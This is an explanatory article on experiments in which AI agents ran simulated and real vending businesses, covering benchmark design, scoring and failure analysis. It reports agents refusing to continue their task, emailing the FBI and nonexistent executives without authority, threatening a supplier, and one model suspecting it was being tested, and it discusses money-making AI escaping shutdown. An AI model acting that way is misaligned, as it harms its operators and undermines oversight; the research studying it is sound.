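# Experiments in which AI agents ran shops, businesses and fundraising drives

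## Why researchers give AI agents a business to run

Since early 2025, researchers have given AI agents small businesses to run and tracked the money. They began with a simulated vending machine and went on to a snack shop in an office, a shop on a San Francisco street and a café in Stockholm. In a separate project, agents raised money for charity. An agent here is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) that runs in a loop, choosing actions through software tools and seeing their results. The researchers want to know whether an agent can earn money steadily and stay on task for months, and how well a good score in a simulation predicts success in a shop with real customers.

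### How an agent restocks a drink

A language model on its own takes in and produces text. It cannot send an email or look inside a fridge. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program that checks the model's output for requests in an agreed format, known as tool calls. The program carries out each request and adds the result to the text, and the model produces its next request from the longer text. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, of the company Andon Labs, used little more than this loop for the first simulated vending machine business, which they describe in detail in *Vending-Bench* (2025).

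Suppose the cola is running low in that simulation. The agent checks the machine's inventory and finds three cans listed. It searches the web for wholesalers and emails one to ask what they sell. When the reply comes the next day, the agent sends an order with the product, quantity, delivery address and an account number to charge. A few days later, the cans arrive in a storage room and the agent gets an email saying so. A sub-agent stands in for the person who would carry them to the machine. The main agent instructs it in ordinary words and can ask afterwards what it did. In the office shop, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Andon Labs staff carried the stock, and the agent's instructions set an hourly price for their labour.

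None of this is hard, but the agent does many other things between the order and the delivery, and the model retains nothing from one request to the next except what the program shows it again. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. Backlund and Petersson set a limit well below what their models could handle, and in most experiments passed on only the latest 30,000 tokens of history (a token is a word or a piece of one). Once the cola order is no longer among those tokens, the model has no record of it. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, quotes Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs giving the same explanation of why an agent forgets what it has ordered.

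The usual remedy is to let the agent keep notes. Backlund and Petersson gave their agent a free-text scratchpad, a lookup table where a label such as "cola supplier" retrieves a saved address, and a database that finds old notes with a similar meaning to the search. A note only helps if the agent writes it, looks it up at the right moment and recognises when it is out of date.

Developers call the prompts, tools, memory and procedures that let a model act as an agent its scaffolding. Scaffolding makes every experiment of this kind harder to interpret, because the same model may do better with clearer instructions or a proper system for tracking customers. Backlund and Petersson kept theirs basic, partly because an elaborate one might suit some models more than others. As a result, a poor score might reflect a weak model or a bare set of tools, since a shop's financial results always depend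 on both.

### Why a long chain of easy tasks

Keeping a business stocked for a year, while prices, suppliers and stock levels change, tests an AI agent's long-term coherence far more than restocking it once. Long-term coherence is the ability to keep pursuing a goal sensibly over thousands of steps without losing track of the facts. Backlund and Petersson took the idea from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had speculated that this ability was what impressive models still lacked to be useful digital workers. They also drew on a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that models benefit far less than people do from having more time.

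METR had used difficult tasks in AI research, though, and failures on difficult tasks are hard to interpret. If an agent fails ten hours into a research project, it may have lost track of its work, or it may never have had the skill. Easy tasks mostly rule out the second explanation. A model that can write an order on day 3 can write one on day 200, so if the orders stop, it has probably failed to keep track of the business over time. It may have forgotten a delivery, for example, or held a false belief about the bank balance that nobody corrected. Backlund said in an interview that the founders wanted "probably [the] simplest business possible", according to The Indie Feed's *The Real-World AI Frontier* (2026).

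Longer tests also expose error rates too small to notice in short ones. If any mistake meant failure, an agent that got each step right 99.9% of the time would pass a 20-step test about 98% of the time. Backlund and Petersson allowed 2,000 messages in a run (one complete attempt at the business). Over that many steps, the agent's chance of making no mistakes would be 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 13.5%. Real shops can recover from mistakes such as a late order, which loses only a few days' sales. A long run therefore largely tests whether the agent notices and repairs an error before basing many other decisions on it.

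The test does not perfectly isolate one ability, since an agent could remember every order it placed and still go broke by paying too much for cola. Andon Labs' more lifelike *Vending-Bench 2* made this problem worse by adding suppliers who try to cheat, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, so the test also measures bargaining and suspicion. The final score combines these abilities, and someone has to read the log of what the agent did to tell them apart.

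### Why count the money

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues that a model's economic usefulness depends on its ability to work for days or weeks without human intervention. A small shop is a cheap way to test this. The agent has to manage stock, prices and cash at once, and its performance can be scored in dollars, without a panel of judges. Backlund and Petersson likewise count managing money and resources among the abilities that many valuable uses of AI would need.

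They add that the same abilities are necessary in many hypothetical scenarios in which AI is dangerous. An AI system runs on computers that somebody pays for, and whoever pays can stop. A system able to earn its own money could in principle rent its own computers and hire people to do what it cannot, so cutting off its budget would no longer shut it down. Anthropic's nearer-term concern is that people with bad intentions will use money-making agents to finance their activities, and its longer-term concern is that more capable AIs will themselves have reason to gather resources without human oversight. Anthropic also calls an AI that can both improve itself and earn money unaided "a striking new actor in economic and political life".

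Running a vending machine can give some evidence of an agent's ability. The owners told the agent to make a profit, so a healthy balance is no evidence that it would pursue money unasked or when forbidden to. In its own monitoring, Andon Labs treats capabilities, meaning how well agents do the job, separately from misbehaviour such as deceiving customers or seeking power (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025).

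Backlund and Petersson acknowledge that developers who train their models to score well on Vending-Bench may bring about the ability it is supposed to warn about. They think systematic evaluation is worth that risk, because without it people would be unprepared when the ability arrives. That is a judgement call. The risk is not remote, since Anthropic and Google use the test at their major model releases, according to an event page by BASIS, which hosted a recruiting evening for Andon Labs.

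### Four ways to count the same shop

There are several ways to answer whether a shop made money. In an invented example, an agent starts a shop with $500. Over 30 days it buys 400 cans of cola at $1 each, sells 150 of them at $2 each, and pays a location fee of $2 a day. On the last evening it can sell the other 250 cans to a passer-by for 50 cents each.

| Measure | If it keeps the 250 cans | If it sells them at 50 cents |
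|---|---|---|
| Revenue (what customers paid) | $300 | $425 |
| Profit (revenue minus the cost of the cans sold and the fees) | $90 | –$35 |
| Net worth (cash plus unsold stock at its purchase price) | $590 | $465 |
| Money balance (cash in the bank) | $340 | $465 |

An agent that keeps the cans has made a profit of $90, even though its bank account is down by $160. An agent that sells them off below cost has higher revenue and more cash, so it would look better to someone who saw only the revenue, but it has turned the profit into a loss.

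The experiments do not all score agents the same way. Backlund and Petersson ranked agents by net worth, which included unsold stock and any cash in the machine. This measure favours agents that hoard stock, since it values 250 cans at $250 even if nobody will ever want them. For the later version, Andon Labs scored agents on their money balance after a year and told them that unrealised profits would not count. Under that rule, selling off the cola at any price on the last evening is the right move, though it would be bad practice in a shop that was opening the next morning.

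Profit depends on which costs the experimenter includes. AI companies charge for their models by the token, and if our imaginary agent had used $150 of computing in the month, its $90 profit would become a $60 loss. In December 2026 Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, an experiment in which agents think up and run their own online businesses for real money. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the experiment's profit figures leave out the cost of computing. A company deciding whether to replace a shopkeeper would have to include that cost.

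### Who runs the experiments

Most of this work comes from Andon Labs, a small start-up founded in 2023 with offices in San Francisco and Stockholm. It describes its purpose as safety, and says it puts agents in charge of real organisations to find problems before they can do widespread harm. AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company, names AI labs as its main customers, and Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, its listing with a start-up investor, says that it builds autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop". In September 2026 the company began opening Pion, the platform behind its own AI-run businesses, to outsiders who want an agent to run theirs, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A few months earlier Petersson, its chief executive, had advised executives to let an AI run a shadow copy of their companies and see how close they were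 to being replaced, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. The company gains commercially when agents look nearly ready and, as a safety evaluator, when they go wrong in interesting ways, so a dull result serves neither interest.

Anthropic ran the office shop with Andon Labs. It was testing its own model in its own office, with its own employees as customers, and it wrote the report.

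AI Digest runs the AI Village, in which several agents, each with its own computer, share a chat room and work towards a goal while the public watches. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, the format came from Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal to give 100 agents a computer each and stream whatever they did. The Village is a show as well as a study, and in its first season visitors could talk to the agents, so the audience was part of the experiment.

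### What each kind of experiment can show

Researchers can rerun the same business only in a simulation. Backlund and Petersson gave every model five attempts from the same starting balance, and they could change the daily fee or the size of the memory to see the effect. The weakness is that a formula decides how many cans customers buy and a language model writes the suppliers' emails, so a profit is evidence only that an agent can master those rules. A collapse may carry over to reality more readily, because a real shop is seldom easier to keep track of, although it does have people around who might point out the mistake.

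The office shop brought in real goods and customers with their own ideas about what to buy, but it gave researchers only one run instead of five, and they could not replay it. Andon Labs reports that people at the AI and technology companies hosting its machines try to trick the agents, often several times a day at each site, and acknowledges that this may make the experiments less realistic. An office shop is therefore a severe test of whether an agent can be fooled, but a poor guide to ordinary demand. The supply side of Anthropic's shop was also partly staged. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool could not reach the outside world.

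An agent running premises open to the public also has to deal with strangers, wages, permits and a landlord. This comes closest to what most people mean by running a business, and journalists can visit to check the company's account. But people still do the physical work, as Lichtenberg notes, and a capable barista can make up for a bad manager's mistakes without outsiders noticing. With only one shop and one café, it is also hard to tell whether poor results are due to the agent or the location.

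The online businesses of December 2026 avoided most of the physical work, and the agents chose which businesses to start. Faisal reports that three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and a bank account, a debit card and web hosting. The businesses ran for 77 hours, which is long enough to find a first customer but far too short to show whether a business lasts.

Fundraising differs from running a shop or business because donors receive no product in return. The agents have no stock to manage and no profit to calculate, and the total raised is comparable to revenue. A fundraising drive can test persuasion, publicity and the ability of several agents to divide up a job. But researchers can't easily separate the effect of those skills from the appeal of the charity or the novelty of being asked for money by a machine.

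## The first simulated vending machine business

Backlund and Petersson gave each agent $500 and a vending machine, charged it $2 a day, and left it to make money. They published the results in February 2025. Better models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the scores are out of date, but the logs are still useful because they show, message by message, how an agent that can order cola ends up with an empty machine.

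### The rules

The machine had four rows of three slots, with two rows for small items and two for large ones. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, decided the size of each product when the agent ordered it. The sub-agent could fill the machine, collect the cash, set prices and count the remaining items.

When the agent emailed a real wholesaler, GPT-4o wrote the reply using information about the company from the search service Perplexity. The prices and product ranges were therefore roughly realistic, though no wholesaler was involved.

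Each tool use moved the simulated clock forward 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the tool. The agent could also skip to the next morning, when it received a list of what customers had bought and a notice of any new email. Because of the 2,000-message limit, an agent that did more each day got through fewer days. The run stopped early if the agent could not pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. An agent that only waited would have used up its $500 after 250 days and gone bankrupt ten days later.

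A typical run took 5 to 10 hours of real time and about 25 million tokens. The total was so much larger than the agent's 30,000-token memory because the program resent the remembered history to the model with every request. The agent's notes had no size limit. To make the database searchable by meaning, the program stored each note with a list of numbers representing its meaning, and returned the notes whose numbers were closest to those of the search.

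### How the program decided what customers bought

GPT-4o also generated three numbers for each product to simulate customer demand, which the program saved and reused: a reference price, the base sales (the units sold per day at that price) and a price elasticity. Elasticity is the percentage change in units sold for each one percent change in price. The program used it to convert the percentage gap between the agent's price and the reference price into a percentage change in sales, then applied that change to the base sales.

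In an invented example, a drink has a reference price of $2.00, base sales of 6 cans a day and an elasticity of 1.5. If the agent charges $2.50, which is 25% above the reference price, sales fall by 1.5 times 25%, or 37.5%, to 3.75 cans a day. If it charges $1.50, sales rise by the same percentage to 8.25 cans a day.

| Price | Cans sold per day | Revenue per day | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
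| $1.50 | 8.25 | $12.38 | $5.78 |
| $2.00 | 6.00 | $12.00 | $7.20 |
| $2.50 | 3.75 | $9.38 | $6.38 |

The lowest price brings in the most revenue and the least profit. On these numbers, the most profitable price is about $2.07. An agent that overpays its supplier should also charge more. If each can cost $1.60, for example, raising the price from $2.00 to $2.50 would increase the daily profit from $2.40 to about $3.38.

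The program then adjusted the figure for the day of the week, the month and the weather. For example, if a Saturday adds 20% and sunshine adds 10%, the 6 cans at $2.00 become 7.92. A further multiplier rewarded a good variety of products and cut sales by up to half if there were too many. If the agent had stocked so many products that it lost a quarter of its sales, the figure would drop to 5.94. Finally, the program added random noise, rounded the result to a whole number and capped it at the number of cans in the machine.

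That cap matters more than the rest of the formula. In the example, overpricing the drink by 25% costs the agent 82 cents a day, while leaving the slot empty costs it the whole $7.20. An agent with mediocre prices can stay in business for months as long as it keeps restocking.

The agents never saw these numbers and had to work out what sold from the daily sales lists. Since the paper was published, however, newer models have been able to learn the method from it. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' later version of the test, describes Claude Fable 5.2 recalling from the paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. This didn't give it the values for any product, and it came twelfth.

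### What the models earned

The results below are averages over each model's runs, except for the lowest net worth, which comes from the worst run. The memory column gives the average day on which the agent's history reached the 30,000-token limit.

| Model | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Days until sales stopped | Days until memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 102 | 51 |
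| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | 67 (end of run) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 89 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 104 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 | 65 | 50 |
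| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 118 | 25 | 111 |

Four of the nine models finished with less than their starting $500 on average. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first by a wide margin, with a mean final net worth of $2,217.93, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. The other two ended at $500 or less, so the three profitable runs averaged at least $3,370. OpenAI's o3-mini was more reliable, with gains in four of its five runs, but much less profitable.

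In its best run, Sonnet tracked each product's remaining units and average daily sales, knew which products sold best, and worked out that sales rose at weekends, as Backlund and Petersson had designed them to. It also asked the sub-agent what it had done more often than the other models did, as they mostly gave an instruction and moved on. Even so, the run with the highest net worth was not especially well managed. When deciding whether to order, Sonnet checked the stock in the machine but overlooked the storage room, so it kept buying new products when it could have restocked from what it already owned. Net worth includes all of this unsold stock at its purchase price.

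The models look less impressive when judged on cash alone. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in the bank, and it wasn't the run with the highest net worth. Sonnet did about as well as the human on cash. Models have improved a great deal since then. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,514.70 in cash on Andon Labs' successor test, which lasts a full simulated year.

The lowest net worth is a poor guide to how badly a run went. Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash share a minimum of $476, which is $500 minus twelve daily fees, and both had runs with no sales at all. When an agent gave up in the second week and stopped using its tools, simulated time stopped too, so it paid no more fees and kept nearly all of its money. GPT-4o sold at least 108 items in every run and still fell as low as $265.65. Backlund and Petersson write that every model went bankrupt in some runs, but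 a run that ended with $476 failed for a reason other than lack of money.

GPT-4o mini had a different weakness. It sold an average of 473 items, more than the human's 344, but charged too little for them, like the shopkeeper in the first row of the example.

### One person, five hours

The human in the table is one person who ran the business for five hours through a chat window, typing messages and choosing tools as the models did. They knew nothing about the task beforehand. They haggled over prices, bought a wide range of products to see what sold, and kept suppliers' email addresses and account numbers in the scratchpad. They didn't notice the weekend pattern that Sonnet found.

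The human participant reached only day 67 and was still selling when the time ran out, so gain per day is a fairer comparison than total gain. The human gained $344.05, or about $5.14 a day. o3-mini gained more in total, an average of $406.86, but its sales alone continued for an average of 86 days, so it gained at most $4.73 a day. Sonnet still ranked first, with an average gain of at least $7.74 a day, because no run by a leading model lasted more than 222 days.

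The human's worst run beat every model's worst run, but the human played only once, while each model played five times and so had more chances to do badly. Backlund and Petersson expect that people's results would vary much less than models' results, based on the participant's own estimate that bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they played. That is plausible, since most adults can keep a vending machine stocked for two months, but one person's estimate is weak evidence. Measuring how much people's results vary would have required more participants.

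The first Vending-Bench also lacked a useful comparison with a simple program, such as one that reorders each product whenever fewer than ten are left and never changes its prices. Such a program has perfect long-term coherence but no intelligence, so an agent that earns less than it does has gained nothing from being intelligent. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer simulation in which agents manage a network of machines from a shared warehouse, included a rule-based program for controlling stock, and four of the five agents did worse than the program. *MerchantBench* (2026), in which agents run an online shop, also showed a substantial gap between the agents and human operators. Both tasks differ from Vending-Bench, but the results make it doubtful that one newcomer's five-hour attempt was a high bar to beat.

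### How the runs broke down

Most of the failed runs went wrong at the same point. After placing an order, the agent received a confirmation email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods were in storage and told the sub-agent to fill the machine. But the goods could arrive later in the day, and then the sub-agent found nothing to stock and reported an error. The agent came up with a false explanation for the error and acted on it, when it only had to wait for the email announcing the delivery or check the storage room again later.

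In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, restocking failed and the agent searched for a way to reach the vending machine company's management. It emailed an executive team that did not exist, warning of imminent business failure. It had also misread the rules, expecting to lose after ten days without sales rather than ten days without paying the fee. About fifty messages later, it announced that the business was closed.

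The simulation had no way to close the business, so it kept charging the $2 fee. The agent had declared the business over and treated the charge as theft. It emailed the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime". If the business really had closed, the charge would have been a real problem, but the report would still have been an overreaction. The agent's reasoning was fairly consistent from one message to the next, but it began with the mistaken belief that a delivery had already arrived.

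Whenever an agent replied without using a tool, the program sent it a fixed reminder to continue its mission. Sonnet answered one of these by refusing, on the grounds that the business was dead and its assets surrendered to the FBI. It answered another with an imitation of a crime database entry, which listed $24 stolen and $476 "under attack", and a later one with a notice that the laws of physics ruled the business out. It went on like this for hundreds of messages, with $476 in the bank and nothing to stop it selling drinks. (The agent in Anthropic's office shop later had a confused episode of its own, about whether it was a person.)

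Other runs began with similar mistakes and took different turns:

- In its second-shortest run, Sonnet blamed poor sales on the machine's location, when the actual problem was that it had not understood how to stock the machine. It looked into permits for a new site, tried to get a tax number and arranged meetings with vendors.
- In o3-mini's worst run, the agent mistook goods in transit for delivered ones and went looking for someone to resolve the problem. Later it began describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of writing them in the required format, so the program could not carry them out. It kept announcing that it was moving on to the next day, and the day never changed. This lasted for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.
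- Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half of its starting money left.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods came, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. The goods then arrived. Haiku emailed the supplier every day with threats of legal action, and cut the notice period from 30 days to one second. The disputed order was worth $272.50, but Haiku's demands passed $30,000, and later $54,000.

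A few agents recovered. Early in one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, and it produced nothing useful for more than 700 messages. It begged for something to do, then began to write a story about itself in the third person. In the story, the agent listlessly checks its inbox, and the model then checked its real one. It noticed from the date on one email that the delivery notice had come after its attempt to restock, and it dropped the false explanation. It asked the sub-agent to fill the machine again and made some sales.

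The same email would presumably have rescued many of the other runs. Unlike them, Gemini 2.0 Flash looked at the evidence again, though it seems to have done so more or less by accident. Haiku wrote to the supplier every day without going back to the storage room. *MerchantBench* found something similar in its agents' notes, where a local error could become a lasting policy.

The simulation may be partly to blame, because so many models misread the same ambiguous delivery date. A clearer message might have prevented the mistake. An order tracker that showed "in transit" would be a small change to the scaffolding, and it could have raised the scores of every model that failed this way. Still, the mistake was easy to recover from, and managers of real shops also have to cope with late deliveries.

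### Early failures and late ones

The trap also affects what the scores measure. Four of the five Gemini 1.5 Flash runs failed within a few days without a single sale, while the fifth reached a high net worth. Two GPT-4o mini runs made money, and the others failed early without significant sales. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal mistake at every step, failures would be spread across the whole run, but these cluster near the start. Much of the difference between runs therefore came from whether the agent got through its first deliveries, which takes only a few days and hardly tests long-term coherence.

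*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that work for long periods, also cites Vending-Bench as a case in which runs vary widely instead of declining smoothly. This limits how far the arithmetic of compounding errors applies to a shop. A run could make money despite dozens of small mistakes, or fail because the agent kept acting on a single one.

Agents also failed more slowly, by gradually doing less after months of successful trading. This kind of failure fits the idea of long-term coherence better. GPT-4o mini stopped operating around day 100. o3-mini did well at first, then went through long periods in which it skipped from one day to the next without ordering or restocking, and its net worth flattened and finally shrank as fees were deducted. All the leading models used their tools much less after about day 120, partly because some runs had already ended, but the idle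 periods are also visible within single o3-mini runs. Sonnet was the exception, following the same daily routine throughout its best run.

Backlund and Petersson tested whether money problems affected performance by changing the starting balance and the daily fee, with five runs of GPT-4o mini for each setting. With $100 instead of $500, the model sold far fewer items, because it had little time to place an order before the fees used up its cash. With $2,500 it sold slightly more, though the runs varied too much for a clear conclusion. With a fee of $5 a day, every run ended before day 100, which is roughly when an agent that sold nothing would run out of money, since $500 covers 100 days of fees.

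When the fee was removed, GPT-4o mini sold less than before, even though it had no running costs and couldn't go bankrupt. It got stuck in loops of waiting for the next day. Backlund and Petersson suggest that the agent lacked the pressure of a recurring cost. Alternatively, the fee may have been ending hopeless runs early, and without it the same idleness went on for longer. Five runs of one small model are too few to show which explanation is right.

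### Did the agents run out of memory?

The 30,000-token memory could have caused these failures in two ways. Models may cope badly with long inputs, so that an agent gets worse as its history grows. Or the agent may lose facts it needs once the oldest messages drop out of the history.

Backlund and Petersson mainly argue against long inputs as the cause of the breakdowns. Every model they tested could accept at least 100,000 tokens, so 30,000 should have been manageable. The input also stopped growing once the memory was full, yet Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after that point, o3-mini for 34, GPT-4o for 15 and GPT-4o mini for 14. If growing input were the whole problem, the agents should have broken down while the memory was still filling. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day sales stopped and the day the memory filled was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear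 relationship and 1 a perfect one.

This is decent evidence that growing input was not the only cause. It is much weaker evidence against forgetting, which would be expected to cause failures after the memory fills. Sales stopped after that point in seven of the nine models, and in three of them within a week (two days later for Gemini 1.5 Pro, three for Gemini 2.0 Flash and six for Gemini 1.5 Flash). Backlund and Petersson conclude in their abstract that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits", which is a stronger claim than these dates support. The logs are better evidence that forgetting did not cause the early failures, because an agent that misreads a delivery date in its first days of trading has not forgotten anything yet. Forgetting could still have contributed to the later decline.

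The correlation is very weak evidence. With nine data points, a standard 95% confidence interval around 0.167 runs from about –0.56 to 0.75, which is compatible with a strong positive relationship or a moderate negative one. The result also depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its memory on day 111, far from the pattern of the other models. Leaving it out raises the correlation to about 0.81. That data point may be unreliable, because the model's mean and lowest net worth are identical to the cent, and so are its mean and lowest sales. Five separate runs are very unlikely to produce such matches, so the figures probably come from one run.

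A correlation of 0.81 wouldn't show that a full memory causes failure, either. An agent that writes more each day fills its memory and reaches its 2,000th message in fewer days, so the two dates would tend to be correlated anyway. Each date is also an average over runs that may have failed in the first week and runs that lasted for months, so it may not describe any actual run.

Backlund and Petersson tested the effect of memory size more directly by running GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with larger memories did worse, which counts against the idea that these agents simply needed more memory. There was also no significant difference in how much the agents used their notes, although an agent with a short memory needs them more. Even Sonnet wrote long daily summaries to its scratchpad and never read them back. But only two of GPT-4o mini's five runs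 at the standard setting made money, so one lucky or unlucky run could change how the three settings rank. GPT-4o mini is also a small model that was already weak at the task, and a stronger one might make good use of 60,000 tokens.

A later experiment suggests the opposite. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-4o mini, artificial tasks such as keeping track of account balances through up to 32 operations. In some attempts the models could see the full history, and in others only a shortened version, with the same number of steps. As the number of steps grew, success fell faster with the shortened history. Presenting all the operations in a single message did not slow the decline. Mittal concludes that the decline is caused by the number of dependent steps rather than the length of the text. In another task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by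 inspecting one link at a time. GPT-4o mini succeeded every time with four links and 7% of the time with sixteen.

Mittal's tasks are much shorter than a vending run, and one wrong step usually ruins the answer, which isn't the case in a shop. Most of the models are also old. Still, Mittal's results conflict with the GPT-4o mini result, which is a good reason not to conclude from Vending-Bench that a small memory is better.

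Another finding may explain the logs better than either account of memory. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on long tasks, giving them the plan and the knowledge they needed so that they only had to carry it out. The models made more mistakes when the text they were reading included their own earlier mistakes. Larger models still had this problem, but reasoning before answering reduced it. In a vending run, once an agent has written a few dozen messages about its failed business, they make up much of what the model reads before writing the next one. A larger memory would hold more of these messages, which could be why 60,000 tokens did not help GPT-4o mini.

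Nobody has tested this on Vending-Bench, and o3-mini fits it poorly, because the model reasons before answering and still repeated the same useless sentence for about 1,300 messages. A simple test would be to stop a run after the agent has gone wrong, delete its mistaken messages but leave the delivery email, and see whether it then fills the machine.

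## Harder simulations of a year in business

In November 2025 Andon Labs replaced its first vending machine simulation with *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent still starts with $500, pays $2 a day and has to stock a machine. The new rules remove several quirks that made the first scores hard to interpret, and add problems like those Andon Labs had with its real vending machines. Other researchers have since built simulations of other businesses, including a software company and an online shop, so it is now possible to test whether models that run a vending machine well can also run other businesses.

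### A full year, with dishonest suppliers

A run now lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 a day. The old limit of 2,000 messages no longer applies, so an agent that uses many messages a day does not lose selling days. An agent also cannot last the year on its savings alone, because the fees total $730.

The agent is called Charles Paxton and manages an outdoor vending machine in San Francisco. Its score is the money in the bank on the last day. Card payments reach the bank within a day, but the agent has to collect cash from the machine, so any cash left there on the last evening presumably doesn't count. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the rules, payments are irreversible and the agent pays $100 for every million tokens it writes. The program trims the agent's history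 at about 69,000 tokens, more than twice the usual limit in the first version.

Most of the new difficulty comes from suppliers. Some quote absurd prices or try bait-and-switch, attracting the agent with one offer and then substituting a worse one. Honest suppliers also try to get as much as they can, so an agent that accepts the first quote overpays. Deliveries can be late, and a trusted supplier may go out of business, so the agent needs a backup. Unhappy customers can write in at any time to demand refunds.

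Andon Labs also gave the agents proper note-taking and reminder tools. These might have saved many of the early runs that went wrong because the agent misread a delivery date.

### The scores so far

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best early result, with an average balance of $5,478. Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 in February 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. In mid-November 新智元 reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it with $16,484, so the best average had tripled in a year. The table lists selected results for agents running a business on their own.

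| Model | Average money balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |

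Most of these scores are averages of five runs. The figures for GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and cover six runs each. With so few runs, small gaps mean little. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by only $245, and Andon Labs gives Opus 5's score a margin of ±$2,094. Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by $970, which is also less than the ±$1,074 margin on Astra's score.

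In September Andon Labs fitted a straight line through the leading models by release date and found a rise of $822 a month. The fit is close, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect, but this is less impressive than it sounds because a series of record-holders can only go up. Newer models often earn less than older ones from the same company. Opus 5.5 fell short of Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 made about half as much as Opus 5. The Grok models, from Elon Musk's AI company, however, improved with every release Andon Labs lists, from $35 for Grok 4.3 to $10,537 for Grok 4.7.

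The same method puts Chinese models about 111 days behind Western ones, but their results are rising faster, by $1,047 a month compared with $822. The 111-day lag equals a gap of about $3,000, which would close in a little over 13 months at those rates. That matches Andon Labs' projection that Chinese models will catch up in October 2027. The projection looks optimistic, though, because the best Chinese model in the September top ten, GLM-5.2, was about $7,200 behind GPT-6 Astra, more than twice the gap between the trend lines.

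The balances also leave out what the AI companies charge to run the models. Andon Labs puts the cost of one simulated year at $810 for GPT-6 Astra, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. If the simulated dollars were real, subtracting these costs would shrink Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from $1,087 to $381.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents operate machines at the same location. Its balances belong on a separate scale, because rivals take customers and push prices down:

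| Model | Alone | In the arena (four games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

GPT-6 Sol came first both when the models ran businesses alone and when they competed, but Grok 4.7 led Opus 5.5 only when they ran alone. Press reports can confuse the two kinds of score. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives $11,182 as Opus 5's winning balance against two rivals, but that figure is, to the dollar, the model's average when running a business alone.

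### Buying cheaply and staying busy

Andon Labs finds that the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and to buy cheaply, either by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers. In the original simulation, o3-mini did not use its tools steadily and sat idle for long periods. Buying cheaply mattered less in that simulation.

Fable 5.2 paid about 40% more for the same goods, according to 新智元. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices. Paying 40% more for a can that should cost $1 and sells for $2 cuts the profit from $1 to 60 cents.

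The model also wondered throughout the year whether it was being tested. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it took a customer's complaint for a test. It was partly right, since Andon Labs had deliberately put dishonest suppliers into the simulation. Andon Labs thinks fear of risk explains only part of the poor result, and the model's memory was also weak. Still, its $9,628 is an uncertain guide to how it would run a shop it believed to be real.

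### Why Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor

Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7, although it was the newer model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares the two and lists mistakes that the company normally sees in much weaker models:

- Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership".
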